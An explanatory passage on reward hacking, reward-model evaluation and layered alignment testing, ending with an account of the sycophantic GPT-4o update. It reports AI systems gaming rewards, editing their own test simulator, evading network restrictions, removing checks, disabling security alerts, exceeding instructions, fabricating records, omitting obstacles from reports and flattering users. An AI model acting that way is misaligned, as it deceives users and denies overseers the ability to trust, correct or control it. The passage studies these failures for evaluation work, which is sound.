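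Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the same effect in language models. Asking people to judge every output would have cost too much, so the researchers used one large reward model in place of human judges and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised language models against these proxies, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. When they picked the best of *n* outputs, the change in gold score closely followed the curve *d*(*a* − *bd*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. This curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to zero at *d* = *a*/*b*. Larger proxy reward models allowed more optimisation before the decline. However, developers need a gold score to find the peak, and they do not have one outside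 such an experiment.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, have since asked how much information a reward must contain to be safe to give to an extremely capable agent. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them. In one example, a coding agent runs software for an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It also edits the simulator that is supposed to test its code. Engineers could patch either problem once they noticed it, but they could not list every such problem in advance.

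The formal result is a lower bound on the number of bits of information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain:

bits ≥ (1/*p*) × KL(*V*, ε)

*p* is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. *V* is the level of performance that counts as safe, and ε is roughly the level that comes from optimising an arbitrary reward. The KL term measures how much a coin flip with probability *V* differs from one with probability ε. With *V* = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and *p* = one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits. Judging which of two outputs is better supplies at most one bit, so developers would need at least about 4 million judgements. With *p* = one in a thousand, they might need only 4,000. Marklund and colleagues think realistic values of *p* are tiny, but nobody has measured one. Their main theorem also assumes that learning whether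 one outcome is good reveals nothing about similar outcomes, although they argue that relaxing this assumption would not help much.

The same work includes a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can improve on the starting point if optimisation is weak enough. The proof shows that a suitable proxy and strength of optimisation exist, but it doesn't give engineers a way to find them.

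### How far is a reward from the one intended?

Skalse and colleagues (2022) gave a definition of reward hacking that engineers can apply to a pair of rewards before any training. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and *J*(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. A proxy is hackable, relative to the true reward and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

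*J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π) < *J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π′) and *J*<sub>true</sub>(π) > *J*<sub>true</sub>(π′)

Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The reward for short calls is hackable because a system earns more by cutting callers off than by helping them.

Almost every proxy fails this test. If the set includes all policies, including random mixtures of them, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Each reward is like an evenly sloping hillside. If two hillsides slope in even slightly different directions, some step goes up one and down the other. Since good proxies and terrible ones are both hackable, engineers also need to know how far apart the two rewards are.

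In 2020, Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions. It first removes differences that cannot affect which policy is best, such as a bonus for progress that the system loses again if the progress is lost. It then takes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of situations and converts it to √((1 − ρ)/2). The result is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

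This example applies that last step to four telephone calls. The corrected reward gives points for solved problems and, in this example, subtracts 0.1 points per minute.

| Call | Short-call reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute, caller cut off | 9 | −0.1 |
| 3 minutes, solved | 7 | 9.7 |
| 8 minutes, solved | 2 | 9.2 |
| 12 minutes, unsolved | −2 | −1.2 |

Over all four calls, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.20 and the distance is 0.63. Without the first call, the correlation rises to 0.85 and the distance falls to 0.27. Engineers who hadn't thought of an assistant hanging up on people would leave that call out and conclude that the two rewards were fairly close.

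STARC, a later family of distances from Skalse and colleagues, gives firmer guarantees about regret after training. Regret is the true reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy, usually given as a share of the gap between the best policy and the worst. If the best assistant would solve 90% of calls, the worst none, and the trained one 60%, the trained assistant's regret is one third. Skalse and colleagues proved that the STARC distance between two rewards sets upper and lower limits on the worst regret that can come from optimising one in place of the other.

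Both methods need the true reward as a reference. Researchers have it in a simulation, where they wrote the reward themselves and want to see how well a learning method recovers it. The telephone company has no formula for a good call, and if it had one, it would train on that. Instead, it could measure the distance between two candidate reward models. A large distance would prove that at least one was wrong, but a small one might only mean both had learned the same mistake from the same supervisors.

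Developers have a sample of human judgements, so they usually measure a reward model's average error on that sample. Fluri and colleagues (2025) proved that a low enough error guarantees low regret. But they also showed that for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model reaches that error and the policy trained with that reward model still has high regret. Penalising the policy for moving away from the starting model does not remove the problem in general.

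A reward model can have a low average error and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose one reply in 10,000 promises a refund that does not exist. Its true reward is 0, the lowest possible, but the reward model gives it 1. The reward model scores every other reply correctly, and the best of them has a true reward of 0.9. The average error is only 0.0001, but a policy that maximises this reward promises the refund every time, and its regret is 100%.

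### Do reward-model benchmarks predict the trained model?

Reward-model benchmarks are public samples of this kind. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users. Five of its six domains test factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), mathematics, safety, and keeping to the question. In these domains, the reward model usually scores four replies and earns a point if the only good one scores highest, so guessing yields 25%. The sixth domain contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring red to green. The leading reward model in the paper's results averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions.

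How well these scores predict results depends on how developers use the reward model. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 replies to questions from other tests. The quality of the chosen replies correlated at 0.87 with the benchmark score. But choosing among 16 replies is weak optimisation, and a rare bad reply will seldom be among them.

Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models for full reinforcement learning. The weakest produced poor results, but benchmark scores otherwise predicted little, since reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest scorers barely improved the policy because their developers had built them from a different base model than the one being trained. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient. They advise developers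 to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using that reward model directly.

Other studies have found the same weakness, which *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the "proxy gap". In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with training results among the top reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training the same model against reward models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The reward rose largely because replies grew longer when the smaller one was used, while the larger one kept reply length much more stable and led to about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition.

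In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for part of the gap. They studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing between two replies. Two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored 87.9 and 88.5 on RewardBench 2. When the researchers trained the same policy against each, the reward rose steadily both times. The policy's results on other tests improved with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B.

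A reward model can choose the better reply for a bad reason, which Lai and colleagues call spurious correctness. In one illustration, a user has frozen during a presentation, and a reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a lecture about the amygdala, but only because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. A policy trained on such judgements can learn to produce bullet points without the sympathy. On RewardBench 2, spurious correctness affected 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's.

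Training a reward model to choose correctly more often does not necessarily produce a better policy. Lai and colleagues trained a smaller reward model, Qwen3-8B, this way and raised its RewardBench 2 accuracy from 82.7% to 89.2%. The policy they then trained against it averaged 57.6 on a set of other tests, slightly below the 58.1 of a policy trained against the original. When they instead rewarded the reward model only if its choice was correct and its stated reason was sound, the resulting policy averaged 59.7.

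Across their reward models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.38 with the policy's later performance. A stricter score, which counts a choice only if the reason is also right, had a correlation of 0.92. The gap would probably be smaller with more models. The comparison uses only about seven, including the one that made the policy collapse, and one extreme case can greatly change a correlation in so small a group. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the stated reasons matched them. A stated reason also may not be the real cause of a choice. Still, asking for the reason takes little effort, and it revealed a difference between two reward models that was not visible in their benchmark scores.

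### Scoring the failures a policy already makes

All these benchmarks use the same outputs for every reward model, whatever system it will train. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead scores the untrained policy's own behavior and uses the scores to predict which failures training will make more common.

The researchers' main case is a robot arm that has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward comes from Robometer, a model that scores the robot's performance from camera images and the written instruction. Before training, the arm succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. After training against Robometer, successes rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the researchers instead rewarded the arm using the simulator's record of whether the arm had completed the task, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer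 failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

Two standard checks would have passed Robometer. The success rate went up during training, and the reward model had been good at telling successes from failures beforehand. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But that figure is an average over two kinds of failure. About 17% of the failures were wrong-drawer openings, and against those a success scored higher only 54% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Against the rest, in which the arm mostly achieved nothing, it scored higher about 91% of the time:

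0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

The formula Gans uses for RLHF also explains the result of training. If training scales each outcome's probability in proportion to exp(*r*/λ), then weak optimisation makes an outcome more common exactly when its average reward is above the policy's overall average. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. Successes and wrong-drawer failures were both far above the overall average, so both became more common and other attempts became rarer, even though Robometer ranked successes above the harmful failure.

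From this rule Luo and colleagues derive a check to run before training:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation tasks.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the candidate reward.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

The last step requires some knowledge of the policy. A wrong-drawer failure can replace any other attempt, so it is compared with the average of all attempts. In a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube on a block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mostly replaced stacking the right cube. That failure is therefore compared only with successes.

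Luo and colleagues ran the check in nine studies, and its prediction was correct in all of them. In the five studies where it flagged the reward, the learned reward produced more wrong-object failures than the true reward. In the other four, it did not. They made seven of the predictions before training and two afterwards. Those two concern Robometer on the drawer task and include the case that first revealed the problem.

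The stacking predictions are the most impressive. Of three similar arrangements of the cubes, the check flagged one, where decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55. Training raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and cut them from 18% to zero in the other two. However, the nine studies are weaker evidence than nine independent confirmations would be, because they cover only two simulated tasks and two of the studies test a repair that the researchers designed to remove the fault the check detects.

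The check also needs only 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. If it flags a problem, optimising less is not a fix, because under Robometer the wrong-drawer failures grew with every step away from the initial policy. Luo and colleagues changed the reward instead. After each attempt, they copied the state of the simulator, put every object the instruction did not mention back in its original place, and had Robometer score the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then earned an average of 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27. Training on this reward raised successes by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points. On a physical robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original reward.

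Luo and colleagues tested the check only on robots, but the reasoning behind it is general. They credit Shapira and colleagues (2026) with identifying the same condition for sycophancy, which RLHF amplifies when flattering replies get more reward than the average reply. The telephone company could try the check on the false refunds. Suppose the untrained assistant handles 500 calls. It solves the problem in 100 (average reward 0.8), promises a non-existent refund in 50 (average 0.7), and fails in some other way in 350 (average 0.2). The false promises score above the overall average of 0.37, so the check flags the reward even though solved calls score highest.

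The company gets that warning only if it has already thought of false refunds as a category. The failure also has to appear in the sample. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has a 60% chance of being absent from 512, and training can create behaviour that the initial policy never showed. Finally, someone has to label the attempts correctly without relying on the reward. The robot's simulator records which drawer moved, but supervisors who read only the call transcripts would count many false refunds as solved problems. The company would therefore have to look up each promised refund in its accounts.

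## How is a layered evaluation built, and what does each layer see?

A check on the reward can only warn about failures that someone has thought of and that the untrained system already makes. Developers therefore keep testing during and after training, using several kinds of checks that rely on different evidence. In a December 2026 post, OpenAI describes three ways it measures alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as its developers intend. The company runs fixed tests, observes models in training and in real use, and uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour. It combines them because nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, and every measurement is therefore a proxy.

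Releases usually involve other layers too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing report published with the model, also covers outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

### Fixed tests and expert testers

When OpenAI finds a way that a model fails, it often builds a fixed test for that failure and runs it on successive models. Current tests check, for example, whether an agent attacks systems outside its task, hides an obstacle from the user, or obeys unauthorised requests from other agents. Because the tasks stay the same, these tests are good at showing that a known fault has got worse. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*,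 2026). Users would seldom notice such an omission, because the report would look as if the job were finished.

A fixed test does not detect faults that nobody wrote a task for. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that calling a model safer than its predecessor means it scored better on a set of tests someone built.

Expert testers, often called red teamers, can change their questions when a reply looks odd. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers who together spoke 45 languages, according to the company's statement in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The testers had several months with versions from different stages of training. Such a group can find faults that appear in languages or professions the engineers don't know. But testers can hold only a limited number of conversations, so they will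 probably miss rare faults, and they can't report an error they don't recognise. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions benchmarks on which models have already overtaken the expert graders.

### Evidence from training and real use

During reinforcement learning, automated monitors can flag suspicious behaviour at each step. OpenAI uses these flags to investigate how training contributes to a problem and to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group in April 2026. According to *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the model's system card, Anthropic found attempts to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of the model's training episodes. In the card itself, Anthropic says that such flags raised some concern, but that it was unclear how the behaviour would carry over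 to real use. The flags record what a model tried in the training environment, which may differ a good deal from an employee's computer.

Replaying real conversations gets closer to ordinary use. OpenAI removes identifying details from past conversations and has different models continue from the same point. If the task involves software tools, a separate language model simulates their responses using a snapshot of the code and a record of the original session. All the models face the same realistic tasks, so they are easier to compare than in live use. However, a simulated tool may respond inconsistently and reveal to the model that it is being tested. Old conversations also contain only what people asked of older models, so they are a poor guide to tasks that nobody attempted before the new model existed.

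In a limited release, a small group uses the model for real work while the developer monitors it. This can expose failures that few testers would have thought of. In one case at OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. OpenAI says this kind of evidence is limited because rare failures may take a long time to appear, monitors miss some of them, and its researchers' work differs from other people's. A safeguard that blocks an action also prevents the company from learning what the model would have done next.

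### Searching for faults, and looking inside

Some failures are too rare or too dangerous for evaluators to wait for them to happen. Monitoring of Mythos Preview's internal use found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 completions. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, a random sample of 2,300 completions would have only a 21% chance of containing such an attempt.

OpenAI gives auditor agents a large amount of computing power to search for misbehaviour in models. An agent changes the task or its surroundings, watches what the model does, and adapts its next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Such a finding shows that the behaviour can occur, but not how often it occurs in use. Audits are also hard to compare, because the auditor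 may take a different path each time.

When an audit exposes a gap in its fixed tests, OpenAI validates the finding and builds a new fixed test from it. Suppose an auditor discovers that the telephone assistant invents a reference number when the billing system is down. The engineers first confirm that this also happens without the auditor's more unusual instructions. They then write 200 test calls with the billing system down and score the old and new assistants on them. After attempting a repair, they run the calls again to measure whether the fault is going away.

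Other tools examine the model's internal activity, the numbers its network computes while producing an answer. When Anthropic's researchers analysed unwanted actions by Mythos Preview, they regularly found activity associated with concealment or rule violation, even where the model's written reasoning gave no clear sign of it. This can help distinguish an accident from a deliberate act when the transcripts look alike. But researchers have to interpret the activity, and their interpretations can assume the wrong structure, according to FAR.AI's summary. Searching for concealment would also do little to detect a badly chosen objective, because an assistant trained to keep calls short, for example, has nothing to conceal when it hangs up.

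### What an outsider's criteria add

Outside evaluators may test for things the developer never thought to measure. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried this by running their own alignment tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. An auditing agent based on Claude played the users, and another Claude model scored the conversations. Most conversations ran to 32 turns, and some ran to 80.

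GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, such as recipes for improvised bombs, when their instructions encouraged cooperation. In most cases the simulated user only had to ask. When a simulated user seemed delusional, models from both companies generally pushed back at first and suggested seeking help, but some became encouraging after a few turns. A test that stopped after one reply would have missed this sycophancy.

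OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in return. On its hallucination tests, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more false statements. A developer that counted only false statements would prefer the Claude models, but one that also wanted answers might not. The outside tests revealed this trade-off, which a single score could have hidden.

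OpenAI found it useful that some of Anthropic's tests, such as those for whistleblowing, covered areas it had not prioritised. It also said that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities. By that account, the exercise widened coverage more than it revealed faults OpenAI didn't know about, although a company has an interest in saying that it already knew about its problems.

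Outsiders also make mistakes that insiders would not. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of transcripts with a tool-use format that Anthropic had designed for Claude. Errors by OpenAI's automatic grader made one Claude result on resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training) look worse than it was. After OpenAI allowed for these errors, the Claude models were about level with o3. Anthropic also could not use tests that required access to OpenAI's private reasoning text. Bowman and colleagues expect such closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising, and suggest that publishing test materials would reach more evaluators.

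### Twenty-four hours before internal use

Developers' employees are often the first people to give a model real work, so a dangerous model can do harm before any public release. Anthropic used to let its staff use a new version as soon as evaluations during training suggested it was ready. But it first held Mythos Preview back from internal agent tools for 24 hours, because it worried a misaligned model might act against the company from inside its systems.

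A team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They included:

- a large automated audit, with a second version in which researchers suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested;
- checks for deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous capabilities;
- a replay of one week of real prompts from internal coding agents;
- a review of the model's recent behaviour in training;
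- attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) or the company's root cryptographic keys.

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, though the checks did reveal some lesser problems. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor flagging it, and it sometimes fabricated steps or submitted proofs it knew were wrong.

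But the most concerning behaviours appeared only later, when staff used the model under monitoring. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving versions earlier than the released one. In an incident described in *Section 4a*, someone asked the model to stop a particular evaluation, and it stopped every user's evaluations.

Anthropic's explanation is that the tests did not put enough pressure on the model in long sessions of independent work. Its automated auditor is poor at simulating very long transcripts, and finding rare behaviours takes many transcripts. The 24-hour window also encouraged the team to focus on the most blatant failures. Restricting access to a few testers protected the company but reduced the variety of tasks. A dozen checks can therefore all miss the same problem. Anthropic still considers the window worthwhile and plans to repeat it, with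 earlier trial runs and more tests inside the tools employees use.

### Catch, correct and try again

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from 2025, proposes a plan for using layers like these on early AI systems with roughly the abilities of a human expert. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The plan accepts that developers may not know how to align such a system reliably at the first attempt, and aims to catch and correct the failures:

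1. Train the model, and audit it at several points using many largely independent methods.
2. If there is a warning sign, look for the cause.
3. Go back as far as necessary in the later stages of training, change what seems to have caused the problem, and try again.
4. Once the audits show no more warning signs, release the model gradually and keep monitoring it. Return to step 2 if new signs appear.

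In a small example from the essay, tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 revealed reward hacking on programming tasks, and adjustments to training partly reduced it.

The plan depends on the premise that if an early system is misaligned enough to cause irreversible harm, some known technique could probably reveal this before the harm occurs. The essay cites an audit in which several independent methods revealed important facts about a model's alignment. It also argues that there had been essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. The second argument is fairly weak, because nobody would have recorded a case that escaped every method. The evidence from Mythos Preview has since been mixed. Tests before internal use missed the worst behaviours, but monitoring during internal use, which the plan counts as a later barrier,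 caught them while Anthropic could still change the training. According to the essay, the premise will probably become less reliable for systems that reason much better than people.

The essay acknowledges that repeating the cycle also creates a danger. Suppose half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, and the checks pass 5% of the misaligned models and all of the aligned ones. If the developers keep trying until a model passes, that model has a 1 in 21 chance of being misaligned. If 95% of attempts produce a misaligned model, the chance rises to 49%, even though the checks are just as good. A long series of failed attempts therefore suggests that the model that finally passes is more likely to be misaligned.

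Retraining can also weaken the checks. Suppose that, in the first example, changes meant to remove a fault only teach models to hide it, and the checks' miss rate rises from 5% to 50%. The chance that the passing model is misaligned then rises to one in three. The essay suggests, as a guess rather than a measurement, that developers with excellent versions of all the methods might repeat the cycle thousands of times without much damage, while those with only two or three might fail after a handful of cycles.

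Treating the cause of a fault instead of its first symptom should reduce this danger. The essay also recommends that researchers who know every check try to build a misaligned model that passes them all. Such a model would reveal a gap in the checks, but failing to build one is only indirect evidence of safety, because the researchers will have left many kinds of misaligned model untried.

### Combining the verdicts

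When the layers disagree, someone has to decide what happens to the release. The strictest rule gives every layer a veto. This makes sense when each layer uses different evidence, since a serious fault may show up in only one of them. The cost is a larger number of false alarms. If five layers each wrongly reject 5% of sound models, and their errors are independent, the share of sound releases they stop is

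1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 22.6%

If each layer wrongly rejects 5% of sound models and the layers err independently, a dozen layers would together reject about 46% of sound models. Five layers would reject only 5% if they always erred on the same models, and 25% if no two ever erred on the same model. For five independent layers to reject only 5% in total, each could wrongly reject only about 1%. Developers would usually achieve that by tolerating worse results, which lets more flawed models through. With each layer still at 5%, requiring two alarms before stopping a release would cut the false alarms from five independent layers to 2.3%, but would usually let through a fault that only one layer can detect.

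A second approach is to weigh the results together. Suppose one candidate model in ten is flawed, and each of five layers flags 60% of flawed models and 5% of sound ones. One layer flags a model and the other four pass it. If all five could have detected the flaw, and their errors are independent, the four passes outweigh the flag and the model has about a 4% chance of being flawed. If only the layer that raised the flag can detect this kind of flaw, the four passes provide no information and the chance is about 57%. Evaluators therefore need to know which flaws each layer can detect before they count a pass in the model's favour.

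OpenAI leaves this weighing to people instead of a formula. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities. Senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. People can take a layer's blind spots into account, but they can also explain away an unwelcome result.

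A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It sets out the claims, the evidence for each and the assumptions behind them, which makes the reasoning easier to check. OpenAI introduced safety cases in 2026. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview (2026) has a similar structure, with a threat model, a method of assessment and evidence. Three days after the date on the report, Anthropic amended it to clarify that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system, a distinction that a combined score would not have shown.

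## Why did OpenAI's review pass the sycophantic GPT-4o update?

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, passed OpenAI's review and went out to hundreds of millions of people. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because it flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what each part of the review measured and why the company released the update. Employees later gave reporters an account that partly differs.

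### What changed in training

For each update to GPT-4o, engineers fine-tuned a base model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models, then applied reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals measured whether an answer was correct and safe, whether it followed the Model Spec and whether users liked it. The weight on each signal shaped the model's behaviour.

The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

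Suppose, for example, that an honest criticism of a business plan scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on user approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If the weight starts at 20% and each of two changes adds ten percentage points, the honest reply still scores higher when engineers test either change alone, but the flattering reply scores higher when they combine the two. The real interaction was probably more complicated, because memory and new data are not rewards. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

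*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the OpenAI teams that examined the update concluded they had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked. If that is right, the specified objective was at fault.

The thumbs reward may not have been entirely new, however. OpenAI's first statement after the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes training on thumbs ratings as normal practice and says that this update focused too much on short-term feedback, whereas the later account calls the ratings an additional signal. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), in the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI had also been training GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Engineers called this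 "local user preference optimization". The April update probably increased the influence of user approval rather than introducing it.

User ratings are also unlikely to be the only source of the problem. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in several model families. In every family, emotional validation and indirectness jumped during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. The base models already tended to accept a user's framing of a problem. GPT-4o itself judged these replies, so the exact levels are somewhat uncertain. Still, OpenAI's training includes the same stage, and the thumbs ratings may have amplified a habit the model already had.

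### What each layer could detect

Four kinds of check stood between the trained model and its release.

| Layer | What it measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness on fixed test sets | Generally good |
| Expert testing ("vibe checks") | How the model came across to experienced staff | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
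| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users seemed to like it |

The offline evaluations included tests of behaviour, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet turned that work into release tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

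OpenAI had already written down the rule that the update broke. The 11 April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating McDonald's food in a hotel room. A reply violates the rule if it praises the poem without mentioning that it lacks the traditional 5-7-5 pattern. Engineers could have tested for this by collecting a few hundred flawed poems, essays and business plans and counting how often each version of the model failed to mention the flaw.

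The choice of test would have mattered. After the release, a user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. A test using bad business plans would probably have exposed this behaviour, but a test of whether the model abandons correct factual answers might have missed it. Conversation length would also have mattered. *FIGS* (2026) evaluated eight newer models over several turns, and 94% of the sycophantic failures it cited came after the first reply.

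OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they were designed mainly to stop malicious users from getting help with harmful acts. In the sycophancy case, the user had no bad intentions and was often the person at risk. The tests on suicide and health were more relevant, but OpenAI acknowledged later that year that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, so good answers to isolated questions would have offered only limited reassurance. OpenAI also evaluated hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress. It reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new products, which might not have included an ordinary personality update.

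In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, the statistics blogger Jessica criticises this division between safety and general behaviour. She calls it naive to treat a chatbot's personality as separate from its safety, given that language models were already known to be able to persuade people of false things. She concedes that the effects of a change in tone are harder to predict than those of giving out specific dangerous information.

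### Approval as reward and as test

In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version and compares them with users who still have the old one. OpenAI's test included thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to the reward. As with the telephone company that both rewarded and tested call length, the test was therefore not an independent check on the reward. If the training worked at all, the update was likely to do well, whether its replies had become more useful or just more flattering.

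A larger test would have measured users' preference more precisely, but it would not have shown why they preferred the new replies. If users prefer the new model in 55% of 1,000 independent comparisons, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. With 100,000 comparisons, it falls to about 0.16.

The side-by-side comparisons had the same weakness. According to Schechner and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on these comparisons and also used them to calculate an internal "win rate". It also tracked the model's rank on LM Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors choose between two models' answers. Early versions of GPT-4o that engineers trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena. This gap was weak evidence of a problem, because people may reasonably value clarity or warmth that a science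 test does not measure. But it was a reason to read the winning replies and find out what people were rewarding.

OpenAI apparently also found usage persuasive, though it was a less direct form of approval. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the April candidate, known internally as HH, beat the other versions in the A/B test partly because its users were more likely to come back each day. A high return rate can mean that a product is useful, but it's a poor measure of whether the product is good for people. When OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people over a month, the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may use a chatbot more.

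OpenAI could have had experts read a sample of users' conversations from the same A/B test and score them for flattery. Those scores would have been evidence that didn't depend on users' approval.

### Why the testers' doubts lost

In the review, only the expert testers noticed something wrong. OpenAI says it considered withholding the update because of their subjective impressions, even though the evaluations and the A/B test were positive. It launched the update because the users who tried the model had liked it, and now calls that the wrong decision.

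OpenAI should have given the three favourable results little weight against the testers' doubts, because none of those evaluations could reliably distinguish flattery from helpfulness. But a company cannot cancel every update that feels odd to somebody. Jessica doubts that people's judgements about a model's personality are stable, or that they indicate much about how risky an update is. OpenAI could have delayed the release long enough to read more conversations and build a small test based on the testers' complaint.

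The accounts differ on how clear that complaint was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. It also says staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had said HH felt off because it was too eager to continue conversations and to validate users with extravagant language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding in the review, but then describing the warning only as a vague feeling is misleading.

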